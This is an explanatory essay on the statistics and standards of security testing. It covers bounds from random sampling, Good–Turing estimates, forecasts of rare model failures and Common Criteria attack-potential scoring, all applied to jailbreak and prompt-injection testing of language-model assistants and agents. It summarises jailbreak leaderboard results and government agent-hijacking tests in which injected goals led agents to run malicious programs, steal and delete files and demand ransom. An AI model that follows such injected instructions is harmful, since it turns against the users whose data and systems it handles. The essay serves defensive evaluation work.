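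The paper reports 89% accuracy for the detector, but its tables are inconsistent about the effect of the similarity check. One shows accuracy falling to 76% when the researchers remove the check, and another shows it falling to 76% when they add it. The totals are therefore somewhat uncertain, but a few wrong verdicts could not explain the strong concentration in two categories.

### Neuron coverage

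A tester with the model's weights could try to measure coverage inside the model. In a 2017 paper on DeepXplore, a tool for testing neural networks, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. A network consists of many small units, called neurons, which each produce a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input.

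There is little good evidence that higher neuron coverage makes a better test. The measure is appealing because a neuron that no test has activated might contain untested behaviour. But in 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images for image classifiers and driving models to increase neuron coverage, and the resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and produced a more lopsided set of predictions.

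Neuron coverage is also a doubtful measure because it checks neurons one at a time, while a network's behaviour depends on combinations of them. If a network had 1,000 neurons that were each on or off, one input that turned them all on would give 100% coverage and leave nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations untested. In a language model, a few pages of ordinary hotel questions may activate most neurons if the threshold is low. A high score would then not show how the model handles planted reviews. The studies above didn't test language models, so a better internal measure may exist, but testers have no good reason to treat neuron coverage as evidence of security.

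### When nothing works

Random sampling gives testers something that coverage lists can't, which is a numerical limit on how common a failure is. By the formula for repeated attempts, a failure with probability *p* stays hidden through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

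Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 random reviews cause no cancellation, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The result doesn't show that the rate is 1% or zero. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

To confirm the Cloud Security Alliance's target of less than 5%, testers would need 59 failed attacks in a row, not 20.

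The trials also have to match the claim. Suppose the testers ran the 300 trials by sending ten reviews 30 times each. The results provide a lot of information about those ten reviews. But if the hotel wants to know what share of all reviews can cause a cancellation, the sample size is only ten, and the upper bound on that share is about 26%.

The bound is also weaker if the judge misses some successful attacks. If the judge detects a share *Se* of them, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*n* · *Se*). For example, a judge that detects a fifth of them raises a 1% bound to 5%.

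A public comparison of leading models shows why the rule is useful and how easily readers can take too much from it. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), working for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, drew on 67 known jailbreak techniques that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 combinations picked at random and 500 picked by an experienced red-teamer. They were looking for "universal" jailbreaks, combinations that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as cyberattacks. In July 2026 they found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, both since superseded.

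With no success in 1,000 random combinations, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. Since 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, the result is compatible with hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks that nobody tried. The 500 chosen combinations can't lower the bound because they aren't a random sample.

The judge missed 23.6% of the answers that people counted as successful jailbreaks. If these misses were spread evenly across requests, a combination that worked on 95% of them would score about 73%, below the 75% mark. Timm and colleagues say that passing their test doesn't guarantee security.

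### From one attempt to many

A limit on the success rate per attempt doesn't tell the hotel how often a persistent attacker will get in. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, by the formula for repeated attempts. But suppose that half the test cases have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half can't be broken at all. The average is still 1%, yet an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one random case succeeds only 43% of the time:

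½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.43.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts, averaged over all test cases. If every case is equally vulnerable and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen case has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If half the cases never fail, more attempts can't raise that chance above 50%. If 1% of the cases fail every time and the rest never do, it stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. The same average rate therefore allows anything from 1% to 63% after 100 attempts, and testers have to repeat attempts on individual cases to narrow that range.

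An attacker who doesn't care which case breaks can avoid the hard ones by trying a new case each time. In the example with two kinds of case, 100 attempts on 100 random cases have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 43% for 100 attempts on a single case. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* makes the same distinction for a stream of messages in which only some are harmful. If a share *h* of messages are attacks on randomly chosen requests, and such attacks succeed at an average rate *θ*, the chance of at least one success in *N* messages is

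1 − (1 − *hθ*)^*N*.

For example, if one message in 1,000 is an attack and 1% of attacks work, a hotel that receives 100,000 messages has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

Testers often make more attempts at some cases than at others, which makes the success rate harder to estimate. Suppose they make ten attempts at each of 100 cases and break 20 of the cases. They have enough money to make ten more attempts at only 40 of the remaining 80, and they break ten of those. They have now broken 30 cases, but it would be wrong to report that 70% of the cases survive 20 attempts, because 40 of the 70 unbroken cases had only ten.

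*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) analyzes such data with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study before anyone knows how long they survive. It multiplies the survival rates from each stage, calculating each rate only from the cases still being tested. In the example, 80% survive the first ten attempts and 75% of those that continue survive the next ten, so the estimated survival rate over all twenty is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. This estimate is fair only if the testers chose the 40 cases at random. If they continued with the cases that looked most promising to attack, the true survival rate is probably higher.

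### The chance of a new kind of failure

The rule of three applies when testers have seen no failures. More often they have seen several and want to know how many surprises are left. I. J. Good published an estimate for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds that turned up exactly once in *n* random trials, the chance that the next trial will show a new kind is about

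*f*₁ / *n*.

This is because any of the *n* trials could have come last. Its result would then have been new only if no other trial had produced the same kind of result. That is true of *f*₁ trials, one for each kind seen exactly once, so the probability that the next trial produces a new kind should be about *f*₁/*n*.

Suppose the hotel's testers plant 1,000 random reviews and see eight kinds of failure, five of them many times and three only once. The chance that the next review causes a new kind of failure is then about 0.3%. This estimate doesn't measure how many kinds remain or how serious they are, and the next new kind could be a strange recommendation or a leak of every guest's address.

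Böhme applied the method to fuzzing, comparing a fuzzer to an ecologist who collects insects in a forest and wonders how many species are still missing. He ran the fuzzer AFL on a program that reads images and counted each path through the program's code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the program had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 447 / 63.6 million, or seven in a million. After 24 hours, the chance had dropped to less than one in a million. No input had crashed the program, so any crash would have been a new kind of behaviour, and the estimate was also an upper bound on the chance of a crash.

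Counting ordinary behaviour as well as failures helps because, if testers count only failures and find none, *f*₁ is zero and the formula puts the chance of a new failure at zero. For an agent, testers could count different sequences of tool calls, as VeriGrey does, but this would likewise miss attacks that change only the text.

The meaning of the number also depends on where the inputs come from. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the formula to reports from people who try software before its release. If those people resemble future users, the result estimates how many users will encounter a new defect, whereas a result based on a fuzzer's inputs describes only what the fuzzer will find next.

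They also prove that the estimate is too high on average, which is the safer direction, but any single estimate can still be too low. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the runs. Testers who want an upper limit with 95% confidence have to add a margin to the estimate.

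They also have to record how often each kind of weakness occurred, because the formula uses those counts. Many reports merge duplicates, which loses the counts. Wei and colleagues, for instance, report 47 unique weaknesses, and readers can't tell from that total how many the search found only once.

### Deciding when to stop

Testers usually look at their results as they go, which can invalidate a statistical guarantee. Suppose the hotel's team decides to stop after 300 consecutive failed attempts. Each time an attack works, the developers block that exact message and the team restarts the count. If the blocks make no real difference and the true success rate stays at 1%, each count has about a 5% chance of reaching 300 by luck. Over ten counts, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

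In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (November 2026), Li, Hays and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure. The bound holds after every trial at once, so testers can check it as often as they like and stop when it is low enough.

The method works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least *u*. After each trial, the gambler's money changes by a factor of

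1 + *λ*(*u* − *X*),

where *X* is 1 if the trial showed a new kind of failure and 0 if it didn't, and *λ* is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. If the gambler does reach $20, the testers can reject the claim with 95% confidence.

With *u* = 1% and the largest bet, the money grows by 1% after every trial without a new failure and reaches $20 after about 301 such trials, almost the same number as in the rule of three. The real procedure needs more trials because it spreads the stake over many bet sizes and starting times. The starting times vary because the chance of a new kind of failure falls as testers discover more kinds, so the claim may be true at first and false later.

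Li and colleagues tried the method on records of people using coding agents. Its bounds were tighter than those from a Good–Turing estimate corrected for repeated looks, and tighter even than those from a version that allows only one look. They also extended the method to imperfect judges and to tests whose tasks differ from real use in a known way. The basic guarantee assumes that test inputs are drawn at random from the same source as future inputs. This assumption may be reasonable for a company that tests on past customer requests.

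### Forecasting rare behaviour

A pass or fail verdict doesn't show how likely a message is to succeed. Two messages may both get a refusal, but if the testers sent each one a million times, one might succeed once and the other 10,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

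First, they estimate the probability that each test message produces the unwanted behaviour. They can calculate this directly for a specific answer if they can see the probabilities the model gives to each token. Otherwise they send the message hundreds of times. They then look at only the ten messages with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line that relates

−log(−log *p*)

to the logarithm of the number of messages. Extending the line gives the highest probability they should expect in a larger set.

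Suppose the worst of 100 messages typically has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The chance has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk in size by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in messages, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 messages and −1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 would then have about a 1.7% chance of success, even though testers may not have seen any of the first 1,000 succeed.

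The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models that are now old. When they used 900 messages to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That is useful for planning but not very precise, since with a forecast of 1% the true probability could be from 0.1% to 10%. Across all their tests of the worst message for misuse, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the messages, was too low 72% of the time.

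They also estimated how many messages would exceed a given probability of success when none in the test had. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, and the simpler method's by a factor of 2,000 or more. The simpler method did so badly because it relied on average messages to predict extreme ones.

Jones and colleagues also found that the risk across all messages can be high even when each message is unlikely to succeed.

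The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many messages as the tests, while popular services handle billions. The method also depends on just ten messages, so an unusual sample can skew the forecast. The researchers assumed that the messages in the larger set came from the same source as the test messages and that nobody adapted them to the model.

### When the attacker chooses the inputs

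All these methods extend results from a sample to the source it came from, but an attacker can use a different source. Let *F* be the set of reviews that cause a cancellation. If the testers draw reviews from a source *D*, a clean test limits *D*(*F*), the share of that source's reviews that fall in *F*. The hotel wants to know *A*(*F*), the share of the attacker's reviews that do. If the attacker were never more than *w* times as likely as the testers to write any particular review, then

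*A*(*F*) ≤ *w* · *D*(*F*),

and a 1% bound with *w* = 10 would become 10%. But nothing forces an attacker to stay within such a limit. If the testers' generator writes only in English and the attacker writes in Welsh, *D* gives those reviews no probability at all, and the test says nothing about them. Even if *F* contains only one review in a billion, an attacker who finds one can send it every time.

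Good–Turing estimation has the same problem. Böhme stresses that his results apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can produce. An adaptive search can break the assumption even for those inputs, because each success changes what the fuzzer tries next. After ten minutes on the image program, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had found a way into a new part of the program.

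The leaderboard shows how much the choice of inputs matters, even when everyone uses the same techniques. For Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the red-teamer's 500 (77%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. Even an accurate estimate of the success rate for random combinations would have been far too low for an experienced attacker. Neither set included attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

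The US government's tests of agent hijacking varied both the attacks and the number of attempts. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the AgentDojo benchmark. CAISI staff first fixed some faults in the benchmark and added more serious goals for the attacker, such as running a malicious program. With colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, they then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office.

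The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time on office tasks that hadn't been used for development, and the strongest new one 81%. Running the old attack on thousands more tasks would have made the 11% more precise without bringing it closer to 81%. The new attacks also worked well in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the particular application.

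CAISI found the rise in average success rate from 57% to 80%, mentioned earlier, in a separate comparison, where it tried the same attacks 25 times on each of five goals. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would have succeeded in practically every case. About a fifth of the cases were evidently much harder than the rest, but not necessarily safe. Even when 25 attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 11% per attempt, at 95% confidence.

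The average also combined goals with very different consequences. One goal was to send a stranger a harmless email, and another was to email a stranger the user's five largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. The agent carried out some goals much more often than others. CAISI warns against dismissing data theft just because its success rate was low, and singles out the malicious program because it succeeded often and could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

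## How Common Criteria grades vulnerability analysis

Testing alone can't rule out an attack, so Common Criteria evaluators also study how a product is built and use what they learn to choose which attacks to try. The five AVA_VAN levels set how thorough this analysis must be and how capable an attacker the product must resist.

### What a certificate covers

Suppose the hotel wants to buy a network gateway, a box that keeps guests' Wi-Fi traffic away from the booking system. It can't inspect the inside of the gateway, so it looks for a certificate. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, explains what such a certificate means, drawing partly on experience evaluating network products at an accredited US laboratory.

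The vendor first chooses the target of evaluation, the part of the product the evaluators will examine. Everything else belongs to the operational environment. In a document called the security target, the vendor states what the target of evaluation does to protect itself and its users, and what the vendor assumes about the environment. For the gateway, the vendor might claim that guests can't reach the staff network and that only an administrator can change the rules. It might also assume that the hotel keeps the box in a locked cupboard.

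Evaluators examine the product only against this document. If the vendor leaves the remote management service outside the target, the gateway can earn a certificate without anyone testing that service. The vendor can also assign a security task to the environment. For example, if a separate company directory checks administrators' passwords, evaluators assume that it does so correctly. Patel accepts that each of these choices may be reasonable but warns that enough of them can leave little for the evaluation to test.

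For some types of product, the security target must follow a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for that type. The US scheme requires the target to match the profile exactly. Much of the world still uses Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), which are packages of requirements for design documents, development practices, functional tests and vulnerability analysis.

The evaluated configuration is the exact version and settings that the evaluators test. They set it up by following the vendor's instructions, and the customer must do the same. If the hotel later switches on a feature that the vendor said to leave off, the certificate no longer applies to its gateway.

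An accredited laboratory evaluates the product and sends a technical report to the national scheme, which reviews it. The public can read the security target and a certification report, but not the laboratory's technical report. More than thirty countries recognise one another's certificates up to a set level of assurance. Evaluations take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

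### The five levels

The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), known as CEM:2022, gives the minimum work for each level of vulnerability analysis. The evidence builds up from one level to the next:

| Level | Kind of analysis | Evidence the evaluators receive | Attacker to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Survey of public information | The security target, the user instructions and the product | Basic |
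| AVA_VAN.2 | Unstructured search | Also the interface specification, the design, the security architecture and a list of third-party components | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Focused search | Also a selected part of the implementation, and results of tests of the basic design | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Methodical analysis | Also the rest of the implementation | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Methodical analysis | The same as level 4 | High |

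At level 1, the evaluators work without seeing the product's design. They search sources such as security forums for known weaknesses, then try the ones a Basic attacker could exploit.

At level 2, the evaluators also look for vulnerabilities in the developer's design documents. The most useful of these is probably the security architecture description, in which the developer explains how the product protects itself from interference and stops people from getting around its checks. The evaluators look for ways to undermine that protection, drawing on their experience of similar products rather than following a fixed plan. Levels 1 and 2 both assess resistance to a Basic attacker, but evaluators at level 2 have a better chance of finding what such an attacker might exploit.

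The list of third-party components matters because a product can inherit flaws from software its vendor didn't write. The gateway might contain an old encryption library with well-known weaknesses, but Patel points out that evaluators can't look up a library they don't know is there. The standard already required the list for levels 2 to 5, but the methodology had no instructions for using it. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) now requires evaluators to check the list against the product and include the listed components in their search for known flaws.

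At level 3, evaluators focus their search on areas of concern. They might notice that one of the gateway's interfaces is so complicated that its programmers probably made mistakes, even though the specification meets every requirement. They can then look at part of the implementation representation, which for software is usually the source code. From this level, the Board also expects evaluators to search public sources such as conference papers and university theses, whereas at levels 1 and 2 it expects only the sort of knowledge they can get from security mailing lists and bulletins.

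At level 4, the evaluators receive the whole implementation and have to plan how they will examine it. They can no longer choose a subset of the evidence, and they should agree on the method with the national scheme.

Level 5 uses the same analysis as level 4, but against a stronger attacker. *Scheme Note 11*, from FMV, the defence agency that runs Sweden's scheme, made this point about an older version of the standard. In that version, the heading for level 5 referred to an "advanced" methodical analysis, but the text described the analysis from level 4.

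### Scoring an attack

The labels from Basic to High refer to attack potential, a score for the effort that an attack needs. Evaluators give an attack points for five factors and add them up, using this table from Annex B of the methodology:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a fortnight 2, up to a month 4, up to two months 7; up to three, four, five or six months 10, 13, 15 or 17 respectively; longer 19 |
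| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack can't work) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Restricted information is what a developer shares with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, while only a few people know critical information. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten copies of it, moderate if less than a month and fewer than 100 copies, and difficult beyond either limit. An attacker can get specialised equipment, such as hundreds of PCs linked over the internet,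 without undue effort, but may have to commission bespoke equipment.

The total falls into one of five bands:

| Total points | Attack potential needed | Levels that the product fails if the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

One successful attack is enough to fail a product. In the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's example, a vendor claims level 5 and an attack rated at 21 points succeeds. That rating is in the High band, which level 5 products must resist, so the evaluation fails. The Board doesn't break down the 21 points, but they could come from an expert (6) with sensitive design information (7) and moderate access (4) who works for three weeks (4) with standard equipment (0).

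If the vendor had claimed only level 4, the product could have passed despite this attack. The evaluators would have recorded a residual vulnerability, meaning a real weakness that attackers of the claimed strength can't exploit. They would have put it in the technical report, which the hotel can't read. In Sweden, FMV requires evaluators to report only residual vulnerabilities from the next band up, because they will seldom recognise harder ones. After a level 2 evaluation, the laboratory therefore needn't mention a weakness that takes Moderate potential to exploit.

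### The pass-number example

The methodology's other worked example is a terminal where users log in with a pass number of four to six digits. No digit may appear twice, and the system rejects runs such as 7654. In the worst case, the user picks only four digits, which gives

10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040

possible numbers. Fourteen of these are runs, seven going up and seven going down, so 5,026 remain and an attacker needs about 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but it resets the count after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes without ever locking it, and will need about 42 hours to get in.

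The Common Criteria Maintenance Board scores this attack at 1 point. A layman can do it with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, so the point must be for taking more than a day but less than a week. But the Board also describes the access as easy, which should add another point. It then says a score of 1 is below Basic, although its table starts Basic at 0. These slips don't affect the verdict, since a system fails every level if an attack with fewer than 10 points succeeds against it.

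In a less extreme case, the score could depend on one judgement about access. If the system required six digits under the same rules, there would be 151,190 possible numbers and the average attack would take about 52 days, which is worth 7 points. If nobody would notice or stop a stranger using the terminal for that long, access is unlimited and the total stays at 7, so the product fails every level. If somebody might, an evaluator could rate access as difficult, because the attacker needs it for more than a month. That rating adds 10 points, bringing the total to 17, and the attack would no longer prevent the product from passing level 3.

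The Board acknowledges that the values in its tables are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies and environments. It lets evaluators choose values between those listed. The basic model leaves out, for example, attacks that rely on an unlikely accident, and the Board warns that several weaknesses may be easier to exploit together than their separate scores suggest.

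It therefore seems best to treat the points as a convention that helps different laboratories reach similar verdicts. A level 4 product fails if an attack worth 19 points succeeds but not if one worth 20 does, though nobody has shown that the second attack is harder in practice. Scores can also fall over time. An attack that once took experts several months may need almost no skill after someone publishes a tool for it, so its rating can drop from High to Basic even though the product hasn't changed.

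### Turning a design into a list of attacks

Evaluators can only score attacks that somebody has thought of. To argue that they have considered enough attacks, they use what the Common Criteria Maintenance Board calls a flaw hypothesis methodology. They read the design evidence, list ways the product might fail, and then attack it to confirm or refute each hypothesis.

From level 2 upwards, they should consider five general kinds of weakness:

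- bypassing, such as skipping a step in which the product checks permission
- tampering with the product or the data it relies on
- direct attacks on mechanisms such as passwords, by guessing
- monitoring, such as inferring a secret from how long a calculation takes
- misuse, such as an insecure setup caused by poor instructions.

For the gateway, an evaluator might read that the software checks an administrator's password when a session opens, but find nothing about checks on later commands. The evaluator would then hypothesize that someone could skip the login and send a command directly, and rank this against other hypotheses by how likely the weakness is to exist, how much effort an attack would take and how much control it would give. It would probably rank high, because a successful attacker could change the rules that keep guests out of the booking system.

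If the gateway rejects the command, the evaluators should find out whether the hypothesis was wrong or the design documents were incomplete. If the documents were incomplete, other conclusions drawn from them may also be wrong. If the command works, the evaluators have confirmed a vulnerability and can score it. Either result may suggest further hypotheses. The evaluators must document each planned test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it and get an equivalent result.

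In a methodical analysis, the evaluators also write a plan before they start. For example, they might plan to go through every interface in the specification and ask what would happen if it received malformed input. The plan has to show that they will consider all the evidence, and they later use it to justify how widely and deeply they tested. At levels 3 to 5, they also have to make sure that penetration tests or ordinary functional tests cover every aspect of the security architecture.

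Coverage in this sense means that the evaluators have considered every part of the documented design, whatever share of possible inputs they tried. This avoids the problem that an attacker has more possible inputs than anyone could test. The weakness of the argument is that evaluators can follow a plan to look at every interface and still fail to ask the right question about one.

### When evaluators may use samples

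Evaluators can sometimes save effort by examining only a sample of the evidence. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board considers this reliable when the evidence is relatively homogeneous, for example because a well-defined process produced it. If the gateway's developers need a colleague's approval for every code change, the approval records will look much alike, so evaluators can check a sample to see whether developers follow the rule. A product's size and complexity alone don't justify sampling. Evaluators should also use larger samples when checking whether the product works correctly than when checking whether its developers follow a process.

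The Board says that evaluators should choose samples that represent the whole set, such as tests from different components, interfaces and types of hardware, rather than sampling at random. To limit bias, someone other than the evaluator should ideally make the selection, and the developer shouldn't know its exact contents in advance.

Deliberate selection makes sense when a random sample might miss an unusual component. But the rule of three and similar methods need random samples, so evaluators who select deliberately can't use them to set an upper limit on the error rate when they find no errors. They can only say that the result gives them some confidence.

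An error in the sample casts doubt on the whole set. If it looks systematic, the developer should correct the problem and the evaluators should take a completely new sample. If it looks like an isolated mistake, the evaluators may accept an explanation once they have confirmed it.

### What a certificate doesn't show

Patel groups evaluation failures into nine classes, from a badly chosen target at the start to a certificate that no longer matches the product. Because the study is qualitative and Patel's first-hand experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, it can't show how common each problem is. It does explain several ways a certificate can mislead a careful buyer.

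Functional tests may cover some requirements more thoroughly than others, and a certificate doesn't show which ones. Evaluators can easily use their own computers to test a gateway when it receives encrypted connections, but when it starts the connection, they depend on the controls the vendor provides and may have to copy test tools onto the device. They may be able to test how the gateway handles failures, such as whether it refuses to start if its self-test fails, only on a specially modified version. The tests also tend to check one requirement at a time, so they can miss problems that appear only when two features interact.

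Buyers told that a product has passed penetration testing may also overestimate the vulnerability analysis, imagining that skilled attackers spent weeks on it. In evaluations against protection profiles, the work is usually much closer to level 1. Evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and test the ones that seem relevant, with a Basic attacker in mind. Patel admits to having less direct experience of this part of the work than of any other, but the account agrees with the methodology.

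Certificates also go out of date. If the gateway's vendor releases a security update, the hotel must either install it and leave the certified version, or keep a version with a known flaw. Vendors can extend a certificate to cover small updates, but updates come out faster than certificates can be extended. The hotel may also leave the evaluated configuration by accident, for example if a technician changes a setting to fix a fault and forgets to change it back. The certificate would not show this. Patel suggests that devices should have a command that reports whether they are still in the evaluated configuration, which seems sensible and fairly easy to add.

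### ROCA and the PIN-entry device

These limits affect more than low-level evaluations. Products can also fail after much deeper ones, as happened with ROCA, a flaw in security chips made by the German company Infineon.

The chips created pairs of RSA keys, each with a public key that anyone may see and a private key that the owner must keep secret. A chip makes each pair from two large secret prime numbers. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) found in *ROCA* that Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which made it practical to calculate the private key from the public one. They estimated that this would cost $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. An attacker could then impersonate the owner or read the owner's encrypted messages without touching the chip.

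The flaw had been present in devices certified at EAL 5+ since at least 2012. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) reported that the flaw affected a billion or more chips worldwide, including those in 800,000 Estonian identity cards.

According to Patel, the certified chips were supposed to resist attackers with High potential. By the methodology's table, the attack on a 1,024-bit key would score far lower once its details were public. It took about 97 days of computing on one processor, so someone proficient (3 points) with a working program and a hundred linked computers (4) could finish within a day (0). The attack needs only public information and no access, which add no points, so the total is 7, which is Basic. The score would have been much higher before the discovery because it would have included the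 work of finding the weakness.

ROCA left buyers who relied on the certificate exposed, but it isn't clear that the vulnerability analysis should have caught it. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from this analysis and leaves the correctness of their implementation to the design review and functional tests. ROCA doesn't fit neatly into either category, because RSA itself was sound and the fault was in how one company's software chose the primes.

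Nemec and colleagues found the flaw by studying statistical patterns in many keys that they had generated on smartcards and exported, without reverse-engineering the chip or its software. Evaluators who have the design evidence therefore won't necessarily find a flaw before outsiders who see only a product's output.

The other well-known case involved a much simpler attack. Patel cites a 2012 article by Murdoch, Bond and Anderson about a certified device on which customers type their card PINs. An attacker could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto an internal communication line. According to Patel, nobody had thought of such a cheap attack. If so, it wasn't on the evaluators' list of hypotheses, and testing that list more thoroughly wouldn't have helped. The people who relied on the device couldn't check the evaluators' reasoning either, because they had no access to the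 certification report.

### Who pays the laboratory

Murdoch, Bond and Anderson also criticised letting the vendor choose and pay the laboratory, as Anderson and Fuloria had in 2009. A laboratory that looks harder may find problems that delay the product, and the vendor can take its next product to another laboratory.

Patel argues that this pressure matters most in vulnerability analysis. Protection profiles specify functional tests step by step, so a laboratory can't easily skip one. Nobody can write similar instructions for finding an unknown flaw, so the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

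The national scheme provides some protection because it reviews the laboratory's work, and from level 4 it should also approve the method. But a reviewer can more easily spot a missing document than an attack nobody thought of. Patel's argument is plausible, though the study doesn't measure how often commercial pressure leads to a weaker analysis. Neither the ROCA case nor the PIN-entry device case proves that it did.

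### What certification still catches

An evaluation can still find faults that matter. Patel thinks the search reliably catches known flaws in third-party software and weaknesses that take little effort to exploit, if the vendor provides an honest list of components. Certified products have had flaws of both kinds, so the search is useful even if it is much less thorough than a determined attack.

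The functional tests also catch false claims. A security target may list twelve encryption options when the device offers only nine, or a gateway may accept a forged certificate that it should reject. Such errors often occur because someone copied the security target from an earlier product or wrote it from a specification sheet. Evaluators find them by trying one option at a time and recording what the device does. Evaluators also have to follow the vendor's instructions themselves, so they discover when those instructions don't lead to the evaluated configuration, and they sometimes have to reset the device.

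For products that face attackers with more than Basic potential, Patel advises vendors to pay for deeper adversarial testing separately.

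## How tests of language models compare with Common Criteria depth

AI companies and governments already commission the kind of deeper adversarial testing that Patel recommends. Their reports on language models don't include attack-potential scores, but some give the hours, people or money involved, so readers can estimate where the attacks would fall on the Common Criteria scale.

### Three hypothetical findings

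Suppose the hotel's testers find three ways for a stranger to cancel a guest's booking. These findings are invented to illustrate the scoring, and the points come from the published attack-potential table:

| Factor | Layman with a public tool | Expert working for a day | Expert working for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, 0 | Public, 0 | Public, 0 |
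| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, 0 | Unlimited, 0 | Easy, 1 |
| Equipment | Standard, 0 | Standard, 0 | Specialised, 4 |
| Total | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Verdict | Fails every level | Fails every level | Meets levels 1 to 3 |

The first two attacks both score in the Basic band, which runs from 0 to 9, so they lead to the same verdict even though one of them takes an expert. If the third were the only attack that worked, the assistant could still pass levels 1 to 3. An assistant with all three weaknesses would fail every level.

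The third score depends on how long the expert needs access to the hotel's own assistant. "Easy" access means less than a day, so the expert would have to do nearly all of the month's work elsewhere, perhaps on a home-made copy. If the attack needed three weeks with the real assistant, access would count as moderate and the total would be 18. If it needed a full month, access would count as difficult and the total would be 24, and the assistant could still meet level 4.

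People who attack a hosted model often need only public information, an ordinary computer and an account. If nobody limits what they do with the account, an expert's score depends entirely on time:

| Time an expert needs | Total points | Levels the system can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two weeks | 6–8 | None |
| Over two weeks, up to two months | 10–13 | 1 and 2 |
| Over two months, up to four | 16–19 | 1 to 3 |
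| Over four months, up to six | 21–23 | 1 to 4 |
| Over six months | 25 | All five |

A system that an expert can break in under a fortnight therefore can't meet even level 1 under these conditions.

### Scores for published attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. It has found one in every system whose safeguards it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

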